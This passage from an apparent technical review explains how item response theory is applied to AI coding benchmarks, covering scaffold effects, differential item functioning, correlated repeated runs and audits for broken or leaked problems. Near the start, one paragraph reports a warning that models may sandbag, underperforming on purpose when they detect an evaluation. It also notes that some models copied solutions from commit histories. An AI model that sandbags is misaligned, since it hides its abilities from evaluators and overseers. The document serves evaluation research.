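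Developers can also update a model without changing its name. Truong and colleagues note that some AI systems change weekly or continuously, so an ability estimate may be out of date before anyone reports it. Evaluators could check for changes in ability by rerunning a fixed set of problems at intervals. But with 100 problems matched to the model's ability, they would detect only changes of more than about 0.55 logits, which is larger than the gaps between most neighbours on a leaderboard.

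Models may also sandbag, or underperform, when they detect an evaluation, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Their study concerns safety benchmarks, but coding benchmark scores would not distinguish low ability from withheld effort either.

### Splitting ability between model and scaffold

If scaffolds matter this much, evaluators would like to separate their contribution from the model's. Ge and colleagues replaced the agent's ability in Rasch's formula with a sum:

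P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Modeling an agent's ability as the sum of a model term and a scaffold term implies that if switching scaffolds adds 0.4 logits to one model's ability, the same switch adds 0.4 to every model's. With this assumption, the formula can predict results for combinations that nobody has run and join leaderboards that share models or scaffolds but few pairings of the two.

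To test the formula, the researchers held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, and predicted which problems those agents would solve. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
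|---|---|---|
| Each problem's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary response model that had seen the held-out results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum closed 80% of the gap between the baseline and the best achievable figure on SWE-bench Verified, and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the baseline is weak because it makes the same predictions for every agent. Much of the gain could therefore come from knowing which model an agent uses, and little from knowing its scaffold.

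Bulut compared a similar formula with a harder baseline, the mean score of the same model's other runs. For SWE-bench Verified agents whose model and scaffold had appeared separately, the formula's predictions of the percentage score were off by 7.4 points on average, and the baseline's by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the errors were 4.1 points for the formula and 4.9 for the baseline, so knowing the scaffold helped slightly.

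Bulut's formula adds a third term for each pair of model and scaffold, which allows a test of whether the sum of the separate model and scaffold terms is enough. It also shows how much each term contributes to the variation in ability.

| Data | Agents' runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping part | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
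| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, overlapping part | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

In the overlapping parts, every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. These rows deserve more trust, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so a high score from one of them could be due to either the model or the scaffold. But there are only 35 overlapping runs, and the scaffold's share there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

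The tests rejected a pure sum of model and scaffold effects on both benchmarks. EPAM's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o only 26%, compared with 38 to 39% in two other scaffolds. Liu and colleagues likewise found significant interactions in six of the nine comparisons they could make. Pair effects are nevertheless small on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31 logits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and some of that is variation between runs or scaffold versions. Bad data can also inflate the estimate. Two faulty result files would have raised the pair variance on SWE-bench Verified more than fivefold if Bulut had left them in.

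The model's share of the variance depends on how widely the tested models range in ability, as the general factor does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the variances were 2.40 for models, 0.22 for scaffolds and 0.10 for model-scaffold pairs. If a group of leading models had a standard deviation of only 0.3 logits and the other two variances stayed the same, the model's share would fall to 22% and the scaffold's would rise to 54%.

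Ge and colleagues caution that the sum may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. Bulut's simulations suggest how large the prediction errors could be. When the pair standard deviation was 0.3 logits, predicted scores for untried combinations were off by about 5 points, and when it was 1.0, they were off by 14 to 15. A model trained in its developer's own scaffold might do well there and much worse in others, and no single ability would describe both results.

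### Problems that are harder for some models than for others of equal ability

In psychometrics, a problem shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. Suppose a benchmark has 80 Python problems and 20 Rust problems. Models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving each Python problem, but A's training included far more Rust. The Rust problems have a difficulty of −1 for A and 1 for B, on a scale where both models have an ability of 0.

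| | Python problems solved | Rust problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 80 | 14.6 of 20 | 54.6 |
| Model B | 40 of 80 | 5.4 of 20 | 45.4 |

These are the expected numbers. A Rasch calibration that gave each problem the same difficulty for both models would put A about 0.37 logits ahead. That gap would double if 40 of the 100 problems were in Rust and disappear if none were, so it depends on how many Rust problems the benchmark happens to include.

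If the benchmark is meant to cover both languages, Rust is better described as a second ability, and A deserves some credit for it. If it is meant to measure debugging skill regardless of language, the Rust problems favour A unfairly. The statistics are the same either way, so someone has to decide what the benchmark should measure.

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a problem is easier for one model than for another of equal ability, as can happen when the problem leaked into only one model's training data. *Code2Bench* (2025) found far fewer logic and runtime errors in Java than in Python, and all the models produced more perfect solutions in Java. If all the models benefit equally, the Java problems are simply easier, and the difference is not DIF.

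Several tests can detect DIF:

- The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts respondents into bands by total score. Within each band it compares the two groups' odds of solving the problem, and then combines the comparisons.
- Logistic regression predicts success from ability, group and the product of the two. An effect of group means that one group has an advantage at every level of ability, and an effect of the product means that the advantage changes with ability.
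- A likelihood-ratio test fits a response model in which the problem has the same parameters for both groups, and another in which they can differ. It then checks whether the second fits significantly better.

All of these compare respondents of equal ability. Without this matching, any problem would appear biased in favour of the stronger group. The matching also needs a set of problems that are fair to both groups, called anchors, which testers have to identify from the same data.

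With only a few frontier models, the tests have almost no power. If an evaluator compares three models from one developer with three equally able models from another, the most extreme result is that one developer's models all solve a problem and the other's all fail. When three of the six models pass, a split that extreme has a 10% probability by chance, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With four models on each side, a perfect split on one problem would be significant. To test all 66 problems in Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a standard correction for multiple tests, an evaluator would need at least seven models on each side, and even then would detect only perfect splits.

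Grouping problems makes such differences easier to detect. In the Rust example, A's advantage on the 20 Rust problems, relative to the Python problems, is 2 logits with a standard error of about 0.78, so one run of the benchmark would often detect it. But the evaluator has to choose the group before looking at the results, and a two-logit advantage is very large. An advantage of half a logit would usually go undetected, yet it could still decide which of two leading models ranks first.

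Zheng and Yang had enough models to measure differential item functioning (DIF), which is how much a question favours one group of models over another of equal ability. They sorted language models into five families, including Llama and Qwen, and adjusted for many dimensions of ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and tested the rankings on models from other owners.

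Removing the DIF questions hardly changed the overall rankings. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47% of pairs of models from different families that were within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Scoring models on random halves with the same mix of questions reversed only 11 to 25% of those pairs. On WinoGrande, the fifth benchmark, removing the DIF questions had no more effect than using random halves.

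No family gained consistently from the rescoring, and a check of the questions' content didn't explain why some questions favoured particular families. Close pairs within the same family also swapped order more often than they did with random halves, though by a smaller margin, so family differences account for only part of the effect. The benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, and the effect may be larger or smaller for code. But the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were only 1.6 points apart in Vals AI's test, and the order of models that close proved unstable in this analysis.

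### How well a single scale still predicts

Defenders of a single scale can accept most of this evidence, because they need only claim that one number predicts results well, which it often does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind Epoch AI's capability index, acknowledges that a model may lead in coding and trail in understanding images, but finds that a single capability score still predicts benchmark scores well.

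Results on coding benchmarks also support treating coding ability as one stable quantity. Liu and colleagues fitted a response model with a single ability to 134 agents. It classified 86.8% of the individual results correctly, compared with 55.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. The 86.8% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because it was measured on the same results used for the fitting. In a stricter check, Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using only scaffolds other than Terminus 2, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. On SWE-bench Verified, abilities under Rasch's formula and the two-parameter formula had a correlation of 0.995, even though the two-parameter formula fitted the data better.

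A single ability score predicts well partly because benchmarks mix many kinds of problems. If an agent is weak at databases and strong at web development, the score overestimates its results on database problems and underestimates them on web problems, and these errors largely cancel in the total. They no longer cancel when the mix changes, for example when a company uses the score to choose an agent for database work alone. Even with the same mix, a model with several abilities can predict better than a model with one, as in She and Lin's trial with a data-analysis agent.

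Almost all the good predictions concern agents of widely different strength. A single scale is therefore adequate for placing a new agent roughly on a leaderboard or tracking progress over several years. For choosing between two leading models, Bulut advises testing each one in the scaffold that will be used. The same reasoning applies to the programming language and the token budget.

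## Whether repeated runs, similar problems and related models count as separate evidence

An evaluator with only a few frontier models can collect many results by running each model repeatedly, rewording the problems or adding older versions of the same models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), for example, analysed 153,990 runs, mostly from 21 models that attempted each problem five times. But those models belong to only seven families, such as Claude, GPT and Qwen. An item response model that treats every run as separate evidence will give error estimates that are much too small.

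### What local independence requires

Programs that fit item response models can multiply the probabilities of individual results only if those results are locally independent. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which fits Rasch's formula to language models' answers about different cultures, lists local independence as a formal assumption.

Under local independence, results depend on each other only through the models' ability and the problems' difficulty. Strong models can therefore pass most problems, and most models can fail hard ones.

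Tambon and colleagues describe a problem that shows how such a connection arises. The task is to write a function that keeps only the integers in a list. GPT-3.5 usually checked each element with Python's `isinstance`, which also accepts True and False as integers, and it failed several times. Code Llama, a weaker model, usually used `type`, which rejects them, and did better. Running GPT-3.5 again would mostly repeat the same mistake. Ten failures would be strong evidence of GPT-3.5's habit, but little better than one failure as evidence of how hard the problem is for other models.

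Problems from the same repository or template can be similarly connected, as can models that share training data, ancestry or a laboratory.

### How much repeated runs are worth

If any two runs by one model on the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, traces to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. Eight runs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 8 / 4.5 ≈ 1.8 independent runs. Eighty would be worth 1.98, and no number of runs could be worth more than 1/ρ = 2.

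The correlation is high when a model nearly always passes some problems and nearly always fails others. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives an example on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

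A 50% success rate can come from differences between problems and from differences between runs on the same problem. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would pass all six runs or fail all six on only 3% of tasks. METR describes such uniform results on two thirds of tasks.

Coding benchmarks show the same mixture. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested newer models three times each on programming the rules of games. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose the variation, five times on 32 coding scenarios.

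| Model | Runs per problem | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR, tasks near its time horizon) | 6 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max (*GameLogicBench*) | 3 | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Kimi-K3 (*GameLogicBench*) | 3 | 15.3% | 36.1% | 48.6% |
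| GLM-5.1 (*AgentLens*) | 5 | 46.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |

"Always" here means in every run so far. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each run solves it in all six runs only about half the time, so more runs would move some problems into the middle column.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, directly measured the correlation between repeated runs on the same problem. They gave 99 recent LeetCode programming problems to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a given model either passed every run or failed every run. The median correlation was 0.74, so five runs gave about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. For predicting performance on new problems, treating a model's 495 runs with the more detailed prompt as independent made the uncertainty intervals about half as wide as they should have been.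 With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

These were single-answer problems at a low randomness setting, and agents can be less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On the hardest questions, the correlation between runs of the same question was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. At a correlation of 0.30, eight runs of a question provide about as much evidence as 2.6 independent runs.

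All these correlations include ordinary differences in difficulty, which a response model already represents with a separate difficulty for each problem. The correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty, such as that from GPT-3.5's habit with `isinstance`, violates local independence. It must usually be lower than 0.74, but none of these studies measures it.

### The beta-binomial remedy

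If every run has the same chance of success, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. The beta-binomial distribution lets the chance vary from problem to problem according to a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The probability of y passes in n runs is

P(y) = C(n, y) × B(y + α, n − y + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, y) counts the possible orders of passes and failures and B is the beta function. The average chance of success is α / (α + β), and the correlation between runs is 1 / (α + β + 1).

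*Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) applies the distribution to the number of girls in a family and estimates α at 41.2 and β at 43.8. The correlation is about 0.01, so nearly all families have the same chance of a girl at each birth. For GPT-4.1 on the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues estimated α at 0.17 and β at 0.11. Both are below 1, so the beta curve is U-shaped, with most problems near 0% or 100%.

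The distribution fits the patterns in the table well. With an average of 50% and a correlation of 0.7, it predicts METR's split into equal thirds. With an average of 34.4% and a correlation of 0.6, it predicts that DeepSWE-preview will solve 17% of problems in all five runs, 37% in only some and 46% in none.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains why the average success rate alone can greatly overstate the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every problem, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs, but it actually solved 52.9%.

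An evaluator can add this remedy to a response model by taking the average chance of success from the usual ability and difficulty formula and estimating the correlation between runs as one extra parameter. The effect is largest on problems that a model never solves. If a problem's difficulty equals a model's ability, eight failures in a row have a probability of 0.4% when the runs are independent, but 20% when their correlation is 0.5. A binomial fit, which assumes independent runs, would therefore make the problem look much harder than the evidence warrants.

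Ignoring the correlation between repeated runs gave badly wrong intervals in a related task, in which language models repeatedly judged the same answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a binomial model, which ignores this correlation, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for it, against human labels. The binomial intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the rate based on human labels in all 42 settings. On one of the two benchmarks, they were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial intervals.

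The beta-binomial isn't always flexible enough, though. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scaled version because earlier researchers found that the ordinary beta curve fitted success rates poorly. Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a fit to half the problems predicted the share of the other half that a model would solve in all five attempts. The error was 7.9 percentage points, slightly worse than the 7.7 from reusing the observed share.

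### Problems from one template or repository

The same formula applies to similar problems. Qiu studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. For one small model, the correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. At that correlation, 100 problems made up of ten variants from each of ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems. Across repeated samples of this kind, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when all 100 problems came from different templates.

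SWE-bench Verified is much less affected. Its 500 problems come from 12 repositories, and across 129 leaderboard submissions, the median correlation within a repository was 0.034. After Qiu grouped the problems by difficulty, the median fell to 0.012. The second figure is closer to a test of local independence, since the response model accounts for difficulty.

Even small correlations between results within a repository matter when it supplies many problems. If each of the 12 repositories supplied about 42 problems, a correlation of 0.034 would make the 500 problems equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.012 would make them equivalent to about 340. The real split is uneven, which lowers both figures. These figures apply to predictions about other repositories and matter less for comparing agents on these 12.

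*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested whether accounting for repositories changes which models lead on five versions of SWE-bench. Resampling problems while keeping each repository's share fixed changed the size of the leading group by at most one model. Treating each repository's problems as a cluster changed the leading group on some versions.

Psychometricians look for such connections with a statistic called Yen's Q3, which *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applies to university grades. For pass-or-fail results, the steps are:

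1. Fit the response model.
2. Subtract the predicted probability of success from each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). The remainder is the residual.
3. For each pair of problems, calculate the correlation between their residuals across all respondents.

If two problems are locally independent, their Q3 should be near zero. A high value means that models that do unexpectedly well on one tend to do so on the other. Using results from thousands of language models, Li and colleagues found an average Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, and only about 1% of question pairs exceeded the common threshold of 0.20. They suspect those pairs share a template or topic.

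The check is nearly useless with a handful of frontier models. With five respondents, roughly three quarters of unrelated pairs would score above 0.20 or below −0.20 by chance. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found Q3 biased even with 48 respondents. It therefore simulated data that satisfied local independence, refitted the response model, and set a threshold that only 5% of simulated pairs exceeded. This controls false alarms, but with a small sample the check will still miss most real connections.

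Many evaluators don't check for local independence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), for instance, assume it when they select grading criteria in *CalibratedRubric* and leave Q3 to future work. When similar problems are easy to identify, a simpler solution is to combine them into one larger problem, which psychometricians call a testlet, and score it by the share of those problems solved.

### Whether new prompts can replace new models

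Tambon and colleagues built TaskEval on this idea. They treated different wordings of a programming problem as one testlet, which gave them many more results from only five models. The design had four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote prompts for each problem at three levels of detail, from a short description to something close to pseudocode, with six wordings at each level. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same.
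2. Each model wrote five programs for each of the 18 prompts, or 90 per problem.
3. The benchmark's tests graded every program, and the share that passed became the model's score on that problem.
4. A response model for scores between 0 and 1 estimated the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties and discriminations.

The response model in step 4 is closely related to the two-parameter formula. It puts ability θ and difficulty b on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected score E satisfies

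ln(E / (1 − E)) = a × [ln(θ / (1 − θ)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

Actual scores vary around E according to a beta distribution. The first version of the study dates from 2024, and its models (GPT-3.5 and four small open models, including Code Llama) are now far behind the best current models. They attempted the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 200 from ClassEval, whose problems involve writing methods within a larger Python class.

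Testing with the new prompts corrected some misleading results. One problem asks whether a list is in ascending order, with a confusingly worded exception for repeated numbers. All five models failed it with the original prompt, but its estimated difficulty across the new prompts was only 0.17. The problems that best separated the models mostly had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4. Paid developers rated 120 of the problems, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the estimated difficulties.

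The response model explained about 93% of the variation in the scores on each benchmark. This is less impressive than it sounds because, on HumanEval+, the response model had 333 parameters to fit 820 scores (164 problems times five models). The 90 programs made each score more precise but did not add respondents. Tambon and colleagues attribute some of the negative discriminations partly to the small number of models, and say that adding models could reverse them.

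Prompt variants can't replace respondents, but they make a difficulty estimate less dependent on one wording. It is unclear how much this helps with newer models. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the median correlation between runs was 0.74 with a detailed prompt and 0.77 with a minimal one, and most models' scores changed by less than three points. But the two prompts differed only in their general instructions, while TaskEval also varied how much the prompt revealed about the solution.

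### Related models

New models also add less evidence if they resemble the ones already included. The 19 SWE-bench Verified agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) use 14 models, including four versions of Claude and three of GPT. Bjarnason and colleagues use three models, two of which are Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

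Unrelated models may also choose the same plausible wrong answer, so these figures overstate the effect of models being related. Kim and colleagues' regression separates the two effects more clearly. Having the same developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, where a shared architecture added another 8. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. This makes it harder to calibrate problems using frontier models, although the pattern may be weaker in coding tests, which record only passes and failures.

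If the leftover correlation between models in one family is 0.5, three such models provide as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 unrelated ones, and 21 models from seven equal families provide as much as 10.5. If all current models share a weakness, the response model will include it in the problem's estimated difficulty. That estimate will be accurate for similar models but not for a new one that lacks the weakness.

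### What more runs can buy

Repeated runs are the right tool for finding one model's success rate on one problem, or on a fixed set of problems. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores for the same agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. As *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports, their analysis implies that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agent configurations on three tasks, and found that the reliability of a configuration's average score rose from 0.39 with one run to 0.76 with five. (A reliability of 1 would mean no random variation between runs.)

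Extra runs on the same problems soon stop improving predictions of performance on new ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 runs spread over 100 problems give a 68% smaller standard error than 400 runs on ten problems when the variance between problems is five times the variance between runs.

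Good new problems are expensive, which strengthens the case for repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a second run becomes worthwhile once adding a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs become the best choice at about 70 to 90 times. Those ratios come from short LeetCode answers, and an agent's eight-hour run costs far more.

The benefit for calibration depends on the number of models used. For the table, we assume that we know the models' abilities, that each model has an average 50% chance of solving the problem, and that the leftover correlation between runs of the same model is 0.5.

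| Unrelated models | Runs by each | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error of the difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.9 | 0.67 |
| 5 | unlimited | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 1 | 40.0 | 0.32 |

Running each of five models eight times instead of once reduces the error in a problem's estimated difficulty by a quarter, and more runs of the same models barely reduce it further. Using the same 40 runs to test 40 unrelated models once each would reduce the error by nearly two thirds, because comparing different models is the only way to tell whether a failure is due to the problem or to something specific to one model.

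## Telling a very hard problem from a broken or leaked one

When every frontier model fails a problem, the problem's tests may be at fault. If the tests reject every correct patch, every model will fail, just as it would on a sound problem that is too hard for all current models.

As with the 12 models in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, either a high difficulty or a low upper limit in the four-parameter formula can explain the failures. More failing runs don't help, because both explanations fit them perfectly.

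A problem that models occasionally pass may still be either very hard or broken. Suppose five equally able models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. It could be sound and 2.2 logits above their ability, or it could be easy for them but have tests that accept only one correct solution in ten. A stronger generation of models would help to tell which, though evaluators would have to wait for it. If five new models are two logits more able, each has a 45% chance of passing the hard problem but still only a 10% chance of passing the faulty one. The probability that all five fail is 5% if the problem is hard and 59% if it is faulty, so five failures would be fairly strong evidence of a fault.

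Liu and colleagues looked for evidence outside the response matrix. Before any of the agents existed, human annotators had estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified problem would take an engineer. Of the 285 problems that all top ten agents solved, the annotators had rated 49% at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 that none of the ten solved, they had rated 14% at under 15 minutes and 33% at over an hour. Liu and colleagues conclude that faulty problems are not the main reason for the shared failures.

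That conclusion is plausible for the group, but any single problem could still be broken. Longer fixes probably come with more tests, and so more ways to reject a correct patch. The 14% is about seven problems that humans judged quick to fix but no leading agent solved. A reviewer might sensibly start with those.

### Passes that don't show ability

A pass can also mislead, because weak tests accept wrong patches. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of all SWE-bench patches count as correct although they fail the developers' own test suite. METR (2026) had project maintainers review patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many. But they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so some rejections reflect strict or changing standards.

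The model may also have had access to the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI guards against this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting later commits and blocking network access. Neither step helps if the solution was in the training data.

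A leaked problem looks easy if every model has seen a solution. If only the newest models have seen it, they pass and older ones fail. Because the newest models are usually also the strongest, an item response model would give the problem a steep slope and therefore extra weight.

Liu and colleagues tested whether older problems, which have had longer to leak, are easier for the top ten agents. The correlation between a problem's year and its success rate was −0.069, too small to distinguish from zero. But all the SWE-bench problems were collected by October 2023, so most of the models could have seen both old and new ones. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which models read only the bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects.

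### Four statistical signs of a fault

When some models pass a problem and others fail it, the pattern of results can reveal a fault. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from Rasch's formula, which implies that results on each problem should correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation means that models with higher total scores tend to do worse on that problem.

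The researchers applied this idea to nine benchmarks, none of which tested coding, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real flaws. In one arithmetic question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models that copied the question's notation. A sound question can also produce a negative correlation if it needs a different skill from the rest.

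The sign of the correlation between a problem and the rest of the test is reliable only with many respondents. Suppose a healthy problem has a true correlation of 0.3. The estimate will be negative by chance about 33% of the time with five respondents, 5% with 30 and 1% with 60. A benchmark of 500 such problems would produce roughly 27 false alarms with 30 respondents and five with 60. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

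A cruder version of the same sign is weak models passing a problem that strong ones fail. It can work with very few models if they differ greatly in ability. Suppose three strong models each have an 80% chance of solving a problem and three weak ones each have a 20% chance. The probability that all the strong models fail and all the weak ones pass is 0.006%. If the chances are 55% and 45%, as they might be for models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard, the probability is 0.8%, and one such reversal in a benchmark of 66 problems would be unsurprising.

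To detect an upper limit below 100% on a problem's pass rate, an evaluator needs models well above the problem's difficulty. If such models pass a sound problem 98% of the time, two or more failures among five would be suspicious, and an upper limit of 20% would almost always produce them. An upper limit of 80% takes more models to detect. With 20 strong models, the evaluator has about a 79% chance of seeing three or more failures, which a sound problem would produce less than 1% of the time. The evaluator also needs weaker models that sometimes pass, to show that the problem is within the strong models' reach.

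A test of item fit compares the whole curve with the data. The evaluator groups models into bands by ability and compares the share that passes in each band with the response model's prediction. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots pass rates this way for three MMLU questions, with 66 models in six bands. For one question, the pass rate rose steadily with ability, and results correlated at 0.84 with the rest of the test. For the other two, the correlation was near zero or negative. With 11 models per band, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so only a gross misfit is visible. Reducing the error to five points would take about 600 models.

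| Sign | Innocent explanation | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or near-zero discrimination | The problem needs a different skill | About 60 |
| Weak models pass and strong ones fail | Luck, or a trap that catches only strong models | Six if far apart in ability, many more if close |
| Upper limit below 100% | The problem is still too hard for the strong models | Five strong models for a limit of 20%, about 20 for a limit of 80%, plus weaker ones |
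| Poor item fit | The response model has the wrong shape or too few abilities | About 60 for gross misfit, hundreds for subtle misfit |

Five frontier models are enough for only the least demanding of these checks, and none of the four helps with a problem that every respondent fails.

### An audit with 114 models

Land and Bikel (2026) make the most thorough use of the upper limit in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. The models dated from 2023 to 2026, and the researchers left out any whose results were nearly identical to another's. Some questions were multiple-choice problems in science and mathematics, and others asked which of several responses was best. Some of those responses contained code, but no question required a model to write any.

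Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 questions whose results agree reasonably well with the overall ranking. Then hold the abilities fixed.
2. For each question, fit the four-parameter formula with the upper limit forced to 1, so that very strong models choose the official answer.
3. Fit it again with the upper limit forced to 0, so that very strong models reject the official answer.
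4. Flag the question if the second fit has the higher likelihood, and rank the flagged questions by the size of the difference.

Restricting the limit to one of two extremes worked better than estimating it freely, because the free estimate was sometimes moderate for a question whose official answer was wrong.

The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those it could fit. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each official answer, and judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong official answer or no single best one, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, it judged 95% of the official answers wrong, leaving aside the debatable ones. Land and Bikel checked the top of the list by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted an official answer when the question was debatable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing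 it hardly changed the ranking.

Some of the false alarms came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had validated. The method flagged six of the 165 questions. Weak models apparently answered these at random, while stronger ones gave the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel assumed all the GPQA answers were right, so one or two of the six could be real errors.

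Precision stayed fairly high with fewer models. The share of the top 100 with wrong answers was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The researchers chose models for each smaller set at even intervals from weakest to strongest, so the result for seven models doesn't apply to seven frontier models of similar ability.

Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 27 questions on which every model except the specialised answer-scorers rejected the official answer. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 of the official answers wrong and five debatable, so none of the questions was simply too hard.

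This last result probably doesn't carry over to coding. A model guessing on a two-way choice picks the official answer half the time, so when more than 100 models all fail, that suggests the official answer is wrong. A model guessing on a coding problem almost never passes, so very hard problems and faulty ones both produce zeros, and the audit can't separate them.

The audit's test for contamination may transfer better to coding. One answer-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged official answers on preference questions, while its peers agreed with 38%. A model that often agrees with wrong official answers may have learned them in training. The coding equivalent is a model that passes tests no one could satisfy from the instructions alone.

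### How SWE-bench Verified failed its audit

SWE-bench Verified had already been through human review. Epoch AI notes that 93 developers took part, with three checking each problem. OpenAI kept the 500 of 1,699 candidates that seemed clear and fairly tested.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's 500 problems were still invalid. Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the top five agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Including problems that only one or two of the agents had solved raises the estimate to about 10%. Epoch AI, which published the review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

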